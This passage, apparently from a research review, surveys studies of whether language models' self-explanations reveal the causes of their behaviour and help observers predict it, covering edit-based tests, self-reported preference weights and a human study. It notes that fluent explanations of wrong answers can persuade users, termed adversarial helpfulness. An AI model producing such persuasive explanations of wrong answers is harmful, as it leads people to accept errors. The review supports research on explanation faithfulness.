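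In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. The model had apparently relied on the range suggested by the names "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues used such investigations to create claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. An observer reads the conversation and estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

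They used these claims to evaluate three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. None improved the observer's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues also found many behaviours in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict even when the chain of thought was visible. Mayne's positive results may therefore depend partly on tasks that already list the possible causes.

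Training models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour improved their predictions on new behaviours, on prompts from another source, and on tests with planted hints. Training them to explain the behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Explanation is the broader task because the model has to find the cause itself rather than assess one that someone else has named.

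### Stated weights and trained-in weights

The true cause is easier to check if the researchers put it there, as Bastings and colleagues did with planted shortcuts. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as natural light and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight from −100 to 100, and the character picks the option with the higher total:

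*score of an option = Σ (weight of attribute · value of attribute)*

Leaving aside the other attributes, suppose natural light has a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.5 for light and 0.2 for ceiling height scores 40 − 8 = 32, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.9 scores 48 − 36 = 12. Macbeth picks the first, although the second has more light.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from those choices.

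The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used. The reporting practice consisted of examples of correct reports for other characters. The characters in the last two rows are new, so the choices there reflect preferences the models already had.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the trained-in weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
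| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80. The first row shows that common sense could not have produced the later reports. The original models had the same common sense, and their reports were almost unrelated to the trained-in weights. That control doesn't cover the new characters. A model might assume that most people like large condos, and both choose and report accordingly.

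Even the reports on trained-in weights do not establish that the models examined their own workings. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices may also have disposed the models to give matching reports without introspecting. The weights summarise behaviour and are estimated from choices, so an accurate report describes what the model tends to choose, not how the network computes those choices. Such a report would still be valuable to a user who wants to know whether a hiring model penalises career gaps.

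This line of research is less connected to rationales. It builds on experiments by Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict their own outputs, and by Betley and colleagues (2025), who made models risk-seeking and asked them about this tendency. Plunkett and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg on faithfulness, but not e-SNLI, CoS-E or ERASER.

### What people do with the explanations

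Most of the observers in these experiments were models, although users are people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as observers. They followed Chen's procedure on the same collection of yes-or-no questions but added a first phase without explanations. They also altered the questions in several ways, such as replacing a key term with a related one, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact.

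Explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as observers by about 0.31 on average for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the observers guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker observer's accuracy was only 0.405 on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is below chance, probably because it declined to predict in many cases and these counted as errors.

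Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, while their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count the accuracy gain as a benefit of explanations, but with about 700 predictions in each phase, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is the clearer result, but the small change in accuracy does little to justify it.

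Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme of free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. People remained unsure when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not address. Some explanations turned a correct prediction into a wrong one by drawing attention to a convincing but irrelevant detail. For example, a participant who had read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

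The language models were poor substitutes for these volunteers, matching their predictions only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their observers had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implies. Mayne's gains come entirely from model predictors, so they can't be used to estimate how much the same explanations would help a doctor or a loan officer.

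An explanation can help someone predict a model without helping them notice its mistakes. If a model consistently applied a false rule and stated that rule in its explanations, its answers would be easy to predict, but a reader who found the rule convincing would still accept the wrong ones.

Recent evidence suggests that explanations for wrong answers often persuade people. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies of this effect, including Palta and colleagues (2026) and Fan and colleagues (2026). Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call it adversarial helpfulness, because the explanation makes an incorrect answer look correct. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, such explanations may make users worse at detecting errors and encourage them to rely too heavily on automated advice.

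As a remedy, they propose having the model supply arguments instead of a decision. In medicine, it could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis could still persuade the doctor, so a trial would need to include cases the model gets wrong and compare how often doctors catch the error with and without the explanation.
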